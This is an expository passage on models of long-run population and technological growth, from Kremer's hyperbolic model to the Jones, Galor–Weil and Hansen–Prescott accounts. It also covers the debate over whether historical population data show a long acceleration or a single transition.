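With an exponent of −0.03, population still grows without limit. Each doubling of population lowers its growth rate by only about 2 percent, for example from 0.1 percent a year to just under 0.098 percent, so growth is almost exponential. Growth would accelerate again if the land share were slightly lower, below 0.32.

If population and research effort both grow by 1 percent a year, the American estimates imply that technology will eventually improve by 0.32 percent a year. This is just short of the 0.33 percent needed to keep income from falling when the land share is one third, but well above the 0.1 percent needed when it is 0.1.

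Kremer called his condition weak, meaning easy to satisfy, because land's share is small. He considered one third a generous estimate of that share, because landlords usually took less than half the crop from tenants who paid in kind, and even extremely poor economies do some work outside farming, such as making clothes and building shelter. He used 0.1 to illustrate an economy that also uses capital, with a share of 0.6 for labour and 0.3 for capital. Adding capital does not change the condition as long as capital grows in step with output. Kremer's reasons suggest that one third is towards the top of the plausible range, although land presumably mattered more to early farmers than it does now.

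The figure of 3.1 is harder to defend for early history. It comes from American data for 1930 to 2015, when research was largely the paid work of specialists, and may be a poor guide to how quickly farmers ran out of ways to improve a plough. Even for modern research, the figure depends on how one measures research effort. Roodman recalculated it for a model in which research uses goods instead of people, adjusting research spending for consumer prices rather than wages, and got 4.0. The exponent is then −0.33 with a land share of one third and 0.6 with a land share of 0.1.

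Roodman thinks a stable economy is unlikely once every input except natural resources responds to output. In his example, resources have a share of 0.1, and constant output would be stable only if φ were below −9. The American estimates of φ are only about −2 or −3. But his conclusion depends heavily on the resource share. With a share of one third, the same formula gives a threshold of −2, and one American estimate is slightly below that and the other clearly below.

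### Kremer's estimate of λ and φ

We can estimate the combined exponent, λ − ν(1−φ), from the history of population, but not λ and φ separately. Kremer took the exponent to be about 1, because the population growth rate had been roughly proportional to population for most of history. Very different research equations fit that value. For example, if the land share ν is one third, λ could be 0 and φ could be 4. Technology would then accelerate regardless of the number of people, and population would grow as technology allowed.

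Kremer rejected this possibility because it does not fit recent economic growth. If φ were 4, a doubling of technology would make its growth rate eight times as high. Technology had roughly doubled since the Second World War, and nothing like that had happened. Any φ above 1 would make the growth rate rise ever faster, which it had not done in the twentieth century. Kremer also found it implausible that φ was 4 until recently and then fell below 1, since systematic science should have made it easier for one discovery to lead to another. If φ is at most 1 and the combined exponent is 1, then λ must be at least 1.

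To get exact values for λ and φ, Kremer added a second equation at the suggestion of the economist Robert Lucas. When research effort grows at a constant rate n and φ is below 1, technology eventually grows at λn/(1−φ). Kremer assumed that technology was growing at 2 percent a year and population in the technologically advanced countries at 1 percent, so λ = 2(1−φ). The historical equation, with a land share of one third, is λ − (1−φ)/3 = 1. The two equations together give φ = 2/5 and λ = 6/5.

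A λ of 6/5 means that doubling the population produces 2.3 times as many discoveries. Kuznets had expected something like this, because invention is concentrated in cities, where people exchange ideas and can specialise. These advantages would have to outweigh the effort wasted when several people work on the same invention.

The calculation requires λ and φ to have stayed the same since prehistory, and the modern economy to have reached its long-run growth rate. It also requires research effort to grow only as fast as population. That last assumption doesn't fit the later finding that American research effort grew by more than 4 percent a year. With research effort growing at 4 percent instead of 1 percent, the same two equations give φ = −5 and λ = 3, so twice as many people would make eight times as many discoveries. Also cutting the land share to 0.1 gives a more believable φ = −1.5 and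 λ = 1.25.

All these pairs satisfy λ > ν(1−φ), but only because Kremer's method starts from an exponent of 1, so they are not separate evidence that the condition held in the past. Separate evidence would require measuring λ, φ and the land share in early societies without using the population record. The American estimates are a poor substitute for such measurements.

### Lee's model: acceleration without a singularity

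*The big challenges in modeling human and environmental well-being* credits Ronald Lee's 1988 model as the first dynamic model in which population and technology affect each other. In the model, natural resources are fixed, population grows faster when income is higher, and technology grows faster when there are more people. Advancing technology also slows population growth directly, so the model can account for falling birth rates since the 1950s.

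Each doubling of population doubles the growth rate in Kremer's simple model. In a simplified version of Lee's model with population alone, it adds a fixed amount to the growth rate, because Lee used logarithms. Suppose both versions start with 100 million people growing at 0.1 percent a year and reach 0.2 percent at 200 million. At 400 million, growth is 0.4 percent in Kremer's version and 0.3 percent in Lee's. At 800 million, it is 0.8 percent in Kremer's and 0.4 percent in Lee's. After 1,000 years, Kremer's population becomes infinite, while Lee's has reached about 940 million.

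The two versions assume different things about how much an extra person adds to the growth rate of technology. In Kremer's, everyone adds the same amount. In the simplified version of Lee's, the first additional 100 million people add as much as the next 200 million, or the 400 million after that. Kremer's assumption has a clearer rationale, which is that a person's chance of having a good idea doesn't fall because more people are alive. But he acknowledged that he and Lee had both chosen restrictive formulas partly to keep the mathematics manageable.

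### Does scarcity prompt invention?

The economist Ester Boserup (1965) offered a different reason why larger populations might have better technology. *The Conditions of Agricultural Growth* argues that farming communities can change their methods without waiting for outsiders to bring new ones, and that the pressure of a growing population leads them to do so. A village with plenty of land can let each field rest for years between crops. Manuring and weeding the same field every year is harder work, and villagers have little reason to do it until there are too many of them to feed the easier way.

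Kuznets argued that more people supply more inventions, while Boserup argued that more people create more need for them. Which of them is right matters a lot for acceleration in a Malthusian economy, because income keeps returning to the same level, so people are no hungrier when there are a billion of them than when there are a million. If invention depended only on hunger, technology would improve at a constant rate and population would grow exponentially.

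Acceleration also requires the number of people to affect how fast technology improves. It could do so in Boserup's account if villagers respond to crowding itself, since the number of people per acre keeps rising even when income does not. Her mechanism would then have much the same effect as Kremer's.

In *Homage to Malthus, Ricardo, and Boserup*, Richerson and Boyd fit both mechanisms into a logistic model whose carrying capacity depends on technology. They measure prosperity as unused capacity per person, so 100 people on land that could support 120 have a prosperity of 0.2. In their version of Boserup's hypothesis, people innovate more as prosperity falls, and very prosperous people neglect or forget technology they already have. Innovation can also depend on population size, as the economist Julian Simon argued. Carrying capacity can also fall in their model. If people damage the environment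 faster than technology compensates, the economy eventually has to contract.

*Population and Technology* (Birchenall, 2007) describes Kremer's model as a synthesis of Malthus and Boserup. But Kremer accepts only Boserup's conclusion that larger populations improve technology, and rejects her explanation that need drives invention. If it did, he argues, people should have put less effort into inventing as they became richer, yet income and the rate of technological change rose together over most of history. This objection is stronger for the last two centuries than for earlier ones, when incomes rose so slowly that most people still had good reason to look for better ways to grow food.

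## How slow reproduction and falling fertility end the acceleration

Kremer's simple model assumes that population instantly reaches the largest number that technology can support, but real populations need time to grow. His full model makes the population growth rate a function n(y) of income per person, and this change is enough to end the acceleration of population.

The function relating population growth to income has a hump. At very low incomes, death rates are so high that population shrinks. At the income ȳ, births balance deaths. Above ȳ, population grows faster as people get richer, until growth peaks at income y*. Beyond y*, people have fewer children as they get richer, and population growth slows.

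Kremer assumes this shape instead of deriving it, but he cites several theories that would explain it. When wages are higher, parents give up more income by spending time raising children, especially when women's wages rise relative to men's. Education may also lower fertility. The studies he cites find that population growth rose with income over most of history, whereas in richer modern societies fertility has fallen as income has risen. This fall is part of the demographic transition, the shift to low death rates and then low birth rates as societies grow richer.

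### When technology outruns births

Income per person stays constant only if population grows 1/ν times as fast as technology, where ν is the land share. With a land share of one third, if technology improves by 0.1 percent a year, population must grow by 0.3 percent. In the simple model, population always grows at the required rate. In the full model, it grows that fast only when income is somewhat above ȳ, so that enough children survive. As population grows, technology improves faster, the required rate rises, and reaching it takes a higher income. Income therefore rises slowly, even while population growth absorbs most of the gains.

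This can continue only up to the top of the hump. In Kremer's data, world population growth peaked at about 2 percent a year in the 1960s. If that is the maximum and the land share is one third, population growth can cancel out technological progress of at most 0.67 percent a year. If technology improves faster than that, population cannot grow quickly enough to keep income from rising. Income passes y*, fertility falls, and even more of the progress goes into higher incomes. With a land share of 0.1, the threshold is only 0.2 percent a year.

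The simple model therefore works well for early history, when technology improved slowly enough for births to keep up. It must eventually fail because human reproduction doesn't keep speeding up with technological progress.

Kremer could not solve the full model exactly, so he used a phase diagram, which shows the direction in which an economy moves from any starting point. Population is on the horizontal axis and income per person is on the vertical axis. Population is constant along a horizontal line at ȳ, grows above it and shrinks below it. Income is constant along a second line, where births exactly offset technological progress. This second line starts at ȳ when population is zero and lies above the horizontal line everywhere else. Income falls to the left of this second line, where there are too few people to improve technology quickly, and rises to the right.

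Suppose a plague leaves a few survivors with plenty of land. Their income is high for such a small population, so population grows faster than technology can support, and income falls until the economy crosses the second line. If people instead start out poorer than ȳ, population shrinks and income rises until it passes ȳ. In both cases the economy enters the region between the two lines, where population and income both rise, and it stays there unless there is another shock.

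Income in that region cannot level off before it reaches y*. If it did, population would grow at some constant rate n, and technology would eventually grow at λn/(1−φ). Income stays constant only if technology grows at νn. But Kremer assumes that λ is greater than ν(1−φ), so technology would grow faster than νn and income would keep rising. This inequality, which also makes a Malthusian economy accelerate, therefore ensures that the economy eventually stops being Malthusian.

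Technological progress may continue to speed up after population growth has peaked. If φ is 1, the growth rate of technology rises as long as population does, and levels off if population levels off. If φ is below 1, the growth rate of technology may rise for a while, because it responds to population growth with a delay. It then settles at λn/(1−φ). Kremer also mentions that population growth may be negative at high incomes, in which case population approaches zero whatever the value of φ.

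### What a maximum birth rate does

Kremer points out in a footnote that his simple model would produce an infinite population in finite time without the demographic transition. A limit on the rate of population growth would also prevent this, even if fertility never fell, because a population that never grows by more than, for example, 2 percent a year is finite on every date.

In the earlier example of the simple model, a population of 100 million that initially grew at 0.1 percent a year became infinite in year 1,000. Suppose instead that it can never grow faster than 2 percent a year. It follows the same path until year 950, when it reaches 2 billion. After that it doubles every 35 years, reaching about 5.4 billion in year 1,000.

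Technology can still accelerate in this example, because φ is 1 and technology's growth rate is proportional to population. Technology follows a double exponential, with no singularity. With a land share of one third, it grows by 0.67 percent a year in year 950 and by 1.8 percent in year 1,000. Its growth rate would reach 30 percent a year around year 1,140 if the planet could hold the 90 billion people alive by then.

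If φ is below 1, a limit on population growth also limits technological progress. If research effort grows only as fast as population, technology may start out growing faster than

λ · (maximum n) / (1−φ)

but it cannot keep doing so.

If population grows at its 1960s peak of 2 percent a year, Kremer's values of λ = 6/5 and φ = 2/5 give a ceiling of 4 percent a year. The ceiling is higher if population grows as fast as biology allows. *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?* (Jones 1999) cites evidence that the highest birth rates in history were about 5 percent of the population a year, so population could grow at about 5 percent if nobody died. The table shows both ceilings for three sets of values, including those Jones used to simulate economic history.

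| Values from | λ | 1 − φ | Ceiling if population grows 2% a year | Ceiling if it grows 5% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kremer | 1.2 | 0.6 | 4% | 10% |
| Jones | 0.75 | 0.5 | 3% | 7.5% |
| Bloom and colleagues | 1 | 3.1 | 0.65% | 1.6% |

Even with Kremer's values and no deaths, total output would grow at only about 13 percent a year, less than half the 30 percent threshold for explosive growth. With a land share of one third, reaching that threshold would require λ/(1−φ) to be above 5, but it is 2 with Kremer's values and about 0.3 with the American estimates.

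The ceiling can be higher while the share of people going into research is rising, but only until that share stops rising. If research effort keeps growing by 4 percent a year, as it has in America, the ceiling in the last row is about 1.3 percent.

### Three accounts of the escape

Kremer's model shows that a Malthusian economy must end if fertility eventually falls as income rises, but it assumes this fall in fertility without explaining it. Economists have since proposed more detailed explanations of how economies left the Malthusian state, with different implications for whether growth should keep accelerating afterwards.

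In Jones's model, people divide their time between working and raising children. At low wages, they spend most of their earnings on subsistence. When wages rise, subsistence takes up less of their income, and they can afford more children as well as more goods. At high wages, an hour spent with children means giving up a lot of goods, so people choose to have fewer children. Death rates fall throughout. Population growth therefore rises and then falls, as in Kremer's hump, but in Jones's model the changes in births result from people's choices.

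As in Kremer's model, living standards keep growing only if λ is greater than ν(1−φ). Otherwise, technology and population still grow forever, but living standards do not, and there is never an industrial revolution. With a land share of one third, the American estimates would imply that incomes never took off, which is another reason to doubt that these estimates apply to early history.

Jones also let the share of output that goes to inventors vary over time, as a measure of property rights. He chose the share for each period so that the simulated population matched historical estimates. He used wars, plagues and other bad times to explain the periods when population stagnated or fell. In the simulation, people produced about 110,000 times as many new ideas per year in the twentieth century as between 25,000 and 10,000 BC. Population growth accounts for a factor of 108, help from earlier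 discoveries for a factor of about 4, and better property rights for a factor of 245.

If the inventors' share had stayed at its nineteenth-century level of 0.4 percent instead of jumping to 5 percent, the simulated industrial revolution would have come more than 300 years later. Jones concludes that an industrial revolution was inevitable, at least for the values he considered, but that it could have come at a different time.

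His result shows that population alone cannot easily account for the timing. It is weaker evidence about property rights, because he did not measure them. He assumed the 5 percent figure and inferred the earlier ones from population growth, so anything else that made invention easier, such as printing or scientific methods, would also appear in the simulation as better property rights.

In the simulation, growth in world income per person peaks at just over 2.5 percent a year around 2125, then gradually falls towards zero, although income itself never stops rising. The simulation also predicts that population growth peaks in 2025, about sixty years later than it actually did, and that the population levels off at around 25 billion in about 2100. (With φ at 0 instead of 0.5, it levels off at more than 250 billion, which Jones calls implausible.) Fertility fell much sooner than his model implies,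 which leaves less room for growth to accelerate.

Galor and Weil (1997), in *Population, Technology, and Growth*, attribute the fall in fertility to the speed of technological change rather than the level of income. If farming methods never change, children can learn everything they need by watching their parents. When methods change quickly, their parents' knowledge goes out of date, and schooling helps people judge the new ones. Parents then choose to have fewer children and educate each of them better.

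Below a certain rate of technological progress, parents in this model see no point in schooling their children. A larger population improves technology faster, and progress eventually passes this threshold. Educated children then improve technology faster still, which makes education more valuable. Population growth rises at first because richer parents can afford larger families. Later, the cost of educating each child outweighs this effect, and population growth falls.

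This order of events fits Western Europe fairly well. Population growth absorbed about two thirds of output growth between 1500 and 1820, 40 percent between 1820 and 1870, and 20 percent between 1929 and 1990. In England and Wales, average schooling rose from 2.3 years for people born in 1801–1805 to 5.2 years for those born in 1852–1856 and 9.1 years for those born in 1897–1906. Fertility there peaked in 1871 and then fell sharply.

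But incomes rose and technological change sped up at the same time in nineteenth-century Europe, so the dates alone cannot show which led Europeans to have smaller families. Galor and Weil cite more direct evidence from India that technological change makes schooling more valuable. A study of the green revolution, the spread of high-yield crops, found that the new technology raised the return to schooling and that more children enrolled in response.

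Whether growth accelerates further in Galor and Weil's model depends on population. If population keeps growing, education and the rate of technological progress both keep rising. If it is constant, they level off, and if it shrinks, they fall. The model does not determine which path population takes. Galor and Weil add that with Jones's research equation, where φ is below 1, technology and population would settle at constant growth rates. These rates would be stable because slower population growth would slow technological progress, which would make schooling less valuable and lead parents to have more children again.

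The model in Hansen and Prescott's *Malthus to Solow* (1998) has no feedback from population to technology. Family farms produce a good using land, labour and capital, and factories produce the same good using only labour and capital. Both technologies improve at constant rates set outside the model. At first the factory technology is too poor to be profitable, so everyone works on farms. Population grows as fast as output, and wages stay constant.

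Because farm wages are constant, factories must eventually become profitable if their technology keeps improving. For example, if factory technology starts at a tenth of the productivity it needs and improves by 0.1 percent a year, it reaches that level in about 2,300 years. Workers and capital then begin to move into factories, where a shortage of land no longer holds down output per person, and incomes start to rise. Growth speeds up during the transition and settles at a constant rate afterwards.

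English wages fit the Malthusian part of this story. Real wages were no higher on average in 1750–1800 than in 1264. From 1410 to 1510, after the Black Death, they were more than 50 percent above normal, while the population was about a third below its trend. Between 1780 and 1989, British output per hour increased 22-fold. Land also became less important. The value of American farmland fell from 88 percent of a year's national output in 1870 to 9 percent in 1990.

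Land's declining importance is good evidence that production changed in the way Hansen and Prescott describe, but it does not show that technology improved at the constant rate they assume. Their model requires the factory technology to improve for centuries before anyone uses it, and it does not explain who improves it or why. Jones's model and Galor and Weil's do explain this, but their explanation depends on population having a strong effect on invention.

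If Hansen and Prescott are right, the industrial revolution was a single shift from no income growth to steady growth, and it gives no reason to expect further acceleration. Their account fits steady US growth since 1820 more easily than a model in which growth keeps accelerating does. The other two accounts can also produce fairly steady growth, but only if population or research effort happens to change in the right way.

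### When the population shrinks

All of these models allow population growth to fall to zero, and it may well turn negative. A constant population requires slightly more than two children per woman. According to United Nations figures from 2019, the average was already 1.7 in high-income countries and in China, 1.4 in Japan, and 1.3 in Italy and Spain. If fertility stayed at 1.7, with about thirty years between generations and no migration, the population would eventually shrink by roughly 0.7 percent a year.

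The UN projects that world population will peak in the mid-2080s at about a quarter above its 2024 level. If φ and λ were both 1 and research effort rose in line with population, the growth rate of technology would rise by the same proportion, for example from 1 percent to 1.26 percent a year, and then start to fall. With the American estimates, it would fall from 1 percent to about 0.4 percent by the mid-2080s, even though population would still be growing.

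World population is only a rough guide to research effort, because a limited number of countries do most of the research. If India and other countries do a growing share of research, the total effort could keep rising well after population peaks.

Jones (2022), in *The End of Economic Growth?*, asks what happens if population shrinks forever. Suppose that it falls at a constant rate η (eta) and that research effort falls with it. If φ and λ are both 1, the growth rate of technology falls at the rate η too. The growth still to come then adds up to a finite amount, and technology can never exceed

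A = A0 · e^(g0/η)

where A0 is the current level of technology and g0 is its current growth rate. If φ is below 1, the limit is

A = A0 · (1 + (1−φ)·g0/(λη))^(1/(1−φ))

In what Jones calls the Empty Planet result, knowledge and living standards stagnate while the population gradually disappears. The name comes from a book on population decline by Darrell Bricker and John Ibbitson.

The table assumes that technology currently grows at 1 percent a year. It shows how much further technology can improve and how long it takes to get halfway to its limit, rounded to the nearest five years. The model does not include land, so income per person rises in proportion to technology.

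| | Population falls 0.5% a year | Population falls 1% a year |
|---|---|---|
| φ = 1, λ = 1 | 7.4 times today's level; halfway in 250 years | 2.7 times; halfway in 95 years |
| 1 − φ = 2, λ = 0.75 | 2.5 times; halfway in 135 years | 1.9 times; halfway in 75 years |
| 1 − φ = 3, λ = 1 | 1.9 times; halfway in 85 years | 1.6 times; halfway in 50 years |

(Jones's article gives the longer halfway times alongside its example of a 1 percent decline, but its formulas produce them only for a decline of 0.5 percent.)

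Even a small population can improve technology without limit if its number of researchers stays constant, but not if that number keeps falling at a steady rate. If 1 − φ is 3 and the number of researchers is constant, technology doubles in about 230 years and quadruples in about 2,100. If the number of researchers falls by 0.5 percent a year, technology never doubles.

Over the next two centuries, though, it makes only a modest difference whether population shrinks or stays constant. After 230 years, technology would be 1.72 times as good as it is now with a shrinking population, twice as good with a constant one, and about ten times as good if it had kept growing at 1 percent a year. Most of the slowdown in this period therefore comes from diminishing returns to ideas, and would happen even if fertility recovered enough to keep population constant.

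Jones does not expect inherited capital or ever better education to make up for a falling population. The remaining people would inherit the machines and buildings of a larger generation, which would give each of them more capital. But capital wears out by 3 to 5 percent a year or more, while population is likely to shrink by 1 percent or less, so most of the inheritance would be gone before it made much difference.

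In Galor and Weil's model, slower technological progress should lead parents to have more children, which could stop the decline in fertility. There is little sign of this so far. Growth in world income per person slowed from 3.1 percent a year in the 1960s to 1.3 percent in the 1980s, yet fertility kept falling.

Jones also asks whether governments could prevent stagnation by encouraging births. Parents in his model value their own children but ignore the ideas those children might contribute to everyone else, so they have fewer than would be best for society. In his example, population shrinks by 0.5 percent a year without intervention. Under the best policy, population would grow by about 1.2 percent a year and income per person by 0.4 percent. People would spend 46 percent of their time raising and educating children, compared with 12.5 percent without the policy. Jones judges the best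 policy by the welfare of a family that cares about how many descendants it has, and he acknowledges that there is no agreed way to count the welfare of people who might never be born.

In his model, the policy fails if it comes too late. As population falls and knowledge accumulates, each additional child's ideas add less to what people already know. Once technology is growing by less than about 0.1 percent a year, even the best policy leads to a shrinking population and stagnation. The risk of reaching that point gives little reason to hurry, though, because his equations imply that it would take about 235 years if technology grows at 1 percent today. By then the population would have fallen by about 70 percent.

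Supporters of degrowth, who want rich economies to shrink, would see low fertility as a necessary adaptation to environmental limits, according to the online essay *Actually, the problem in the world is that there are too many rich people*. They dispute whether growth is desirable, but this doesn't undermine Jones's argument about ideas.

Jones does not present the result as a forecast. Population could grow again if death rates fell close to zero, and machines could do research in place of the missing people. Groups with high birth rates could also become the majority. He mentions Israel's ultra-Orthodox community, where women have had more than seven children on average in recent decades. A group that makes up 1 percent of the population and grows by 3 percent a year would outnumber everyone else in about 130 years if the rest shrank by 0.5 percent a year. But its children and grandchildren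 would have to keep having large families, and the descendants of most large families in the last two centuries have not done so.

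## What the history of population shows

In Kremer's model, a larger population improves technology faster, and better technology supports a larger population. If both effects held until fertility began to fall, the growth rate of world population should have risen in proportion to population. The growth rate should have stayed constant if technology had instead improved at a steady rate for reasons unrelated to population.

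### A million years of growth rates

Kremer tested this on growth rates for 37 periods between one million BC and 1990. For the time before 10,000 BC he used estimates by the ecologist Edward Deevey. For 10,000 BC to 1900 he used the *Atlas of World Population History*, which Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones published in 1978, and for later decades mostly United Nations figures. He then fitted a straight line:

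growth rate (percent a year) = 0.524 × population (in billions)

The line's constant is too small to distinguish from zero. Each additional billion people was associated with growth about half a percentage point faster. The line accounts for 92 percent of the variation in growth rates (R² = 0.92). For the 27 periods after 200 BC, when Roman and Chinese censuses begin to provide some evidence, the slope was 0.537 and the R² was 0.91.

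World population was 3.019 billion in 1960. On Kremer's line, it would have become infinite 1/(0.00524 × 3.019) = 63 years later, in about 2023. That is close to von Foerster's date because Kremer followed a similar method. The line also implies that today's population of 8.2 billion should be growing by 4.3 percent a year.

Kremer then let the growth rate depend on population raised to a power, the B in von Foerster's equation. Four versions, differing in how they weight the periods and whether they include years after 1960, gave exponents of 0.91, 1.03, 1.22 and 1.43. He warned against taking the exact values too seriously, because quite different exponents fit almost equally well. But all four are far from zero, the value for exponential growth.

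The table compares his line with his data over longer periods. The line gives a range for each period because population rises during that period.

| | Population at start and end (millions) | Actual growth per year | Growth on Kremer's line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000–1000 BC | 4 to 50 | 0.03% | 0.00–0.03% |
| 1000 BC–AD 1 | 50 to 170 | 0.12% | 0.03–0.09% |
| AD 1–1000 | 170 to 265 | 0.04% | 0.09–0.14% |
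| 1000–1500 | 265 to 425 | 0.09% | 0.14–0.22% |
| 1500–1800 | 425 to 900 | 0.25% | 0.22–0.47% |
| 1800–1900 | 900 to 1,625 | 0.59% | 0.47–0.85% |
| 1900–1950 | 1,625 to 2,516 | 0.87% | 0.85–1.32% |
| 1950–1970 | 2,516 to 3,693 | 1.92% | 1.32–1.94% |
| 1970–1990 | 3,693 to 5,333 | 1.84% | 1.94–2.79% |

The fit is much worse in the middle of the table than the R² suggests. In the first millennium AD, population grew about a third as fast as in the first millennium BC, although it was more than three times as large at the start. Growth did not clearly exceed that earlier rate until after 1500.

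This has little effect on the R² because the eight growth rates from 1900 or later, out of 37 in total, account for about three quarters of the variation. A line that fits the twentieth century will therefore have a high R² even if it fits the Middle Ages badly. When Kremer gave longer periods more weight, the R² fell to 0.62, though the slope barely changed.

Kremer thought population growth was already accelerating before the industrial revolution. He pointed out that population grew by less than 0.001 percent a year from 200,000 to 10,000 BC, by 0.037 percent from then until AD 1, and by 0.073 percent from AD 1 to 1600. He attributed some of the slow periods to disasters, such as the Black Death and the Mongol conquests. He tested statistically for a break in 1800 and found none in the full data, but could find one when he left out the years after 1960. He thought it plausible that research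 had become more productive around 1800.

Even a perfect fit would not prove that population drove technology, because anything else that accelerated in the same way would fit as well. Kremer found that the calendar year explains almost nothing, but that some exponential functions of the year could replace population in his regression. He doubted that many economic variables had followed such a path. The regression also tests both links of the model at once, so it cannot show how strong either is.

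### Five regions without contact

Kremer's other test is whether larger populations develop technology faster. Around 10,000 BC, melting ice raised the seas and flooded land bridges, almost ending contact between the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island. If all five started with similar technology and the same population density, the larger regions had more potential inventors and should have become more technologically advanced.

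| | Land (million km²) | Population around 1500 | People per km² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 407 million | 4.85 |
| Americas | 38 | 14 million | 0.36 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 200,000 | 0.026 |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 1,200–5,000 | 0.018–0.074 |
| Flinders Island | 0.0007 | 0 | 0 |

(The area of Flinders Island is the 680 square kilometres in Kremer's text. His table lists ten times as much, apparently by mistake.)

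In 1500, regions with more land had more advanced technology. The Old World was the most advanced. The Americas had farming, cities and elaborate calendars, while mainland Australians lived by hunting and gathering. Tasmanians lacked the mainland's boomerangs, spear-throwers and stone tools with handles, and had lost the ability to make bone tools. The last people on Flinders Island died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. Kremer calculated that if technology had nothing to do with initial population, the chance of this ranking would be 1 in 24 for the four regions still inhabited, and 1 in 120 for all five.

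These odds are correct if every order is equally likely, but large regions have advantages besides more inventors. Ashraf and Galor (2011), in *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch*, build on the work of Jared Diamond, who traced the early start of farming in some places to their climate, the size and orientation of their continents, and their wild species. A large continent is likely to have more plant and animal species worth domesticating. Eurasia also stretches from east to west, so crops could spread far within a climate that suited them. The Old World might have led for these reasons even if the number of inventors made no difference.

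Geography explains less about Tasmania. Neither Tasmanians nor mainland Australians farmed, so a shortage of suitable crops cannot be why Tasmanians had fewer tools. Diamond himself attributed the difference to Tasmania's small population. Flinders Island adds very little evidence. At the starting density that Kremer assumed for every region, it would have had about 20 inhabitants, and a group that small can die out in one bad season whatever its technology.

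The model predicts the ranking of regions by population density better than it predicts the densities themselves. For it to match the Old World's density in 1500, population growth would have to rise by 3.35 percentage points for each additional billion people, more than six times the slope in Kremer's regression. The same calculation gives the Americas 0.056 people per square kilometre, about a sixth of the actual figure. It correctly implies that density in Australia and Tasmania would hardly change in 11,500 years. Kremer could raise the American figure to about 0.2 by assuming that the world had 10 million people in 10,000 BC instead of 4 million, and by treating sub-Saharan Africa as another isolated region.

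### Where the early figures come from

Both tests depend heavily on McEvedy and Jones, whose *Atlas* is also the source other economists usually use. In *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World*, Guinnane (2021) examined how they arrived at their numbers. They admitted they had almost no data for Germany before the late Middle Ages. For Burma, they knew of one count of houses in 1783 and colonial censuses from 1871, yet they gave population figures back to 400 BC. They assigned 35 percent of all countries the same growth between AD 1 and 1000.

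McEvedy and Jones also preferred their world total for AD 1 partly because it lay closer to an exponential curve, which the demographers John Caldwell and Thomas Schindlmayr called "a dangerous circularity". For early periods, McEvedy and Jones often estimated a country's population from how many people its type of economy could support.

Kremer had considered such problems and argued that they would bias the data against his theory. If McEvedy and Jones filled gaps with exponential curves, the curves would hide any acceleration. Random errors would hide it too, because underestimating a population makes its later growth look faster, so small populations appear to grow quickly. This argument answers concerns about random errors and smooth curves well. It is less convincing if McEvedy and Jones assumed that farmers were much more numerous than foragers and that populations rose after each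 great invention, because their figures would then already contain part of the theory.

Kremer also repeated his regression with three other sets of estimates and got slopes of 0.497, 0.522 and 0.816. These results support his finding less than they appear to, because the twentieth century dominates each set and, according to Guinnane, McEvedy and Jones had made sure that their world totals roughly agreed with earlier ones.

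Better data would probably not change the order of the isolated regions by population density. Estimates of the population north of Mexico before European contact have ranged from 1.2 million to 18 million, but the Americas as a whole would have needed 186 million people to match the Old World's density. The growth rates are much more sensitive to errors in the data, since they depend on differences between uncertain population estimates.

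### Long acceleration or a single change?

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel (2020) concluded that there was very little evidence for hyperbolic growth before modern times. As far as he could tell, Kremer's figures for 10,000 to 400 BC all come from one speculative paragraph in an older book. He agreed that growth sped up in the centuries around the industrial revolution, but he thought this could equally have been a single shift from slow to fast growth or the last stage of a long acceleration.

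Garfinkel also looked at archaeological evidence that economists had not used. Some researchers count radiocarbon-dated remains from each period, assuming that more people leave more remains. In several regions, these counts show a burst of growth sometime between 10,000 BC and AD 1, which the researchers usually link to the start of intensive farming. This looks more like a jump than a steady acceleration, though Garfinkel gave about a one in three chance that the counts are useless for telling the two apart.

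When he modeled the population growth rate as a power of population, using the figures up to 1700, the exponent was between about −0.2 and 0.5. That range excludes Kremer's value of 1 but includes 0, which corresponds to exponential growth.

Roodman objected in the comments on the post that Garfinkel had focused on the wrong number, because any exponent above zero, not just 1, leads to a singularity. Garfinkel accepted this. His range leaves the main question open because it includes both exponential growth and fairly strong acceleration.

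Roodman also defended Kremer's statistics against Garfinkel, who had written that the regressions showed only that growth is faster than it used to be. But if a model has the wrong shape, its errors tend to come in runs, with the curve too high for several periods and then too low for several more. Kremer was one of the few to check for this, and his results were mixed. The Durbin–Watson statistic, a standard measure of such runs, is about 2 when successive errors are unrelated, and it was 1.1 in his main regression. Kremer suggested that the pattern might have changed around 200 BC, which is also when the quality of the evidence changes.

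Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, agreed with Garfinkel that the figures for AD 1 to 1500 were too noisy to show much. He noted that an error of a factor of 1.5 in the population of AD 1 would matter a great deal. McEvedy and Jones put that population at 170 million, which implies that growth rose from 0.037 percent a year in the ten thousand years before AD 1 to 0.061 percent in the next 1,500. If the population was 255 million, growth fell from 0.042 to 0.034 percent. The higher figure is a realistic possibility. Among the alternative estimates Kremer used, Colin Clark's is 256 million for AD 14, and the midpoint of John Durand's range for AD 1 is 300 million.

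But Christiano did not think that discarding these figures favoured a one-off change. The main alternative to hyperbolic growth was a series of three exponentials, for foraging, farming and industry. Such a model has three growth rates and two transition dates to adjust, so it should fit the data better than a hyperbola even if it is wrong. Christiano had also simulated continuously accelerating growth with large random shocks, and found that individual runs often looked like two exponentials joined together.

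He also argued that three exponentials fit badly after 1500, the period with the best data. In Kremer's figures, growth rose from about 0.25 percent a year in the sixteenth century to 0.45 percent in the late eighteenth, 0.8 percent in the late nineteenth and 2 percent in the 1960s. The rise was interrupted at times, but no single date marks a switch from one constant rate to another. Garfinkel replied that a change from farming to industry could take several centuries and need not follow a neat curve. He added that the arrival of maize and potatoes from the Americas had given growth an unusual boost at the start of this period.

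The years since 1500 make up only 4 percent of the time since 10,000 BC but contain more than a third of the doublings of population. Their weight as evidence therefore depends on whether one measures time in years or in doublings. They are a large part of the evidence if growth speeds up with each doubling, as it does on a hyperbola, but a much smaller part if revolutions are equally likely in any century.

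Besides doubting the data, Garfinkel thought that population before 1500 grew largely because people cleared land, kept more draft animals and adopted crops from elsewhere, and that new inventions played a smaller part than in Kremer's model. Farming and industrial economies also differ in their energy sources, schools, laws and attitudes to progress, and he thought it unlikely that one equation could cover both.

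Roodman answered that economists count most of these things as technology, and that larger populations might also improve laws and institutions faster by trying out more of them. Christiano added that a long list of causes makes a sudden change less likely, unless they all changed together. Garfinkel thought they had, perhaps because each helped cause the next. In one account he cited, by the historian Robert Allen, growing trade raised English wages, and high wages and cheap coal then made it profitable to invent labour-saving machines.

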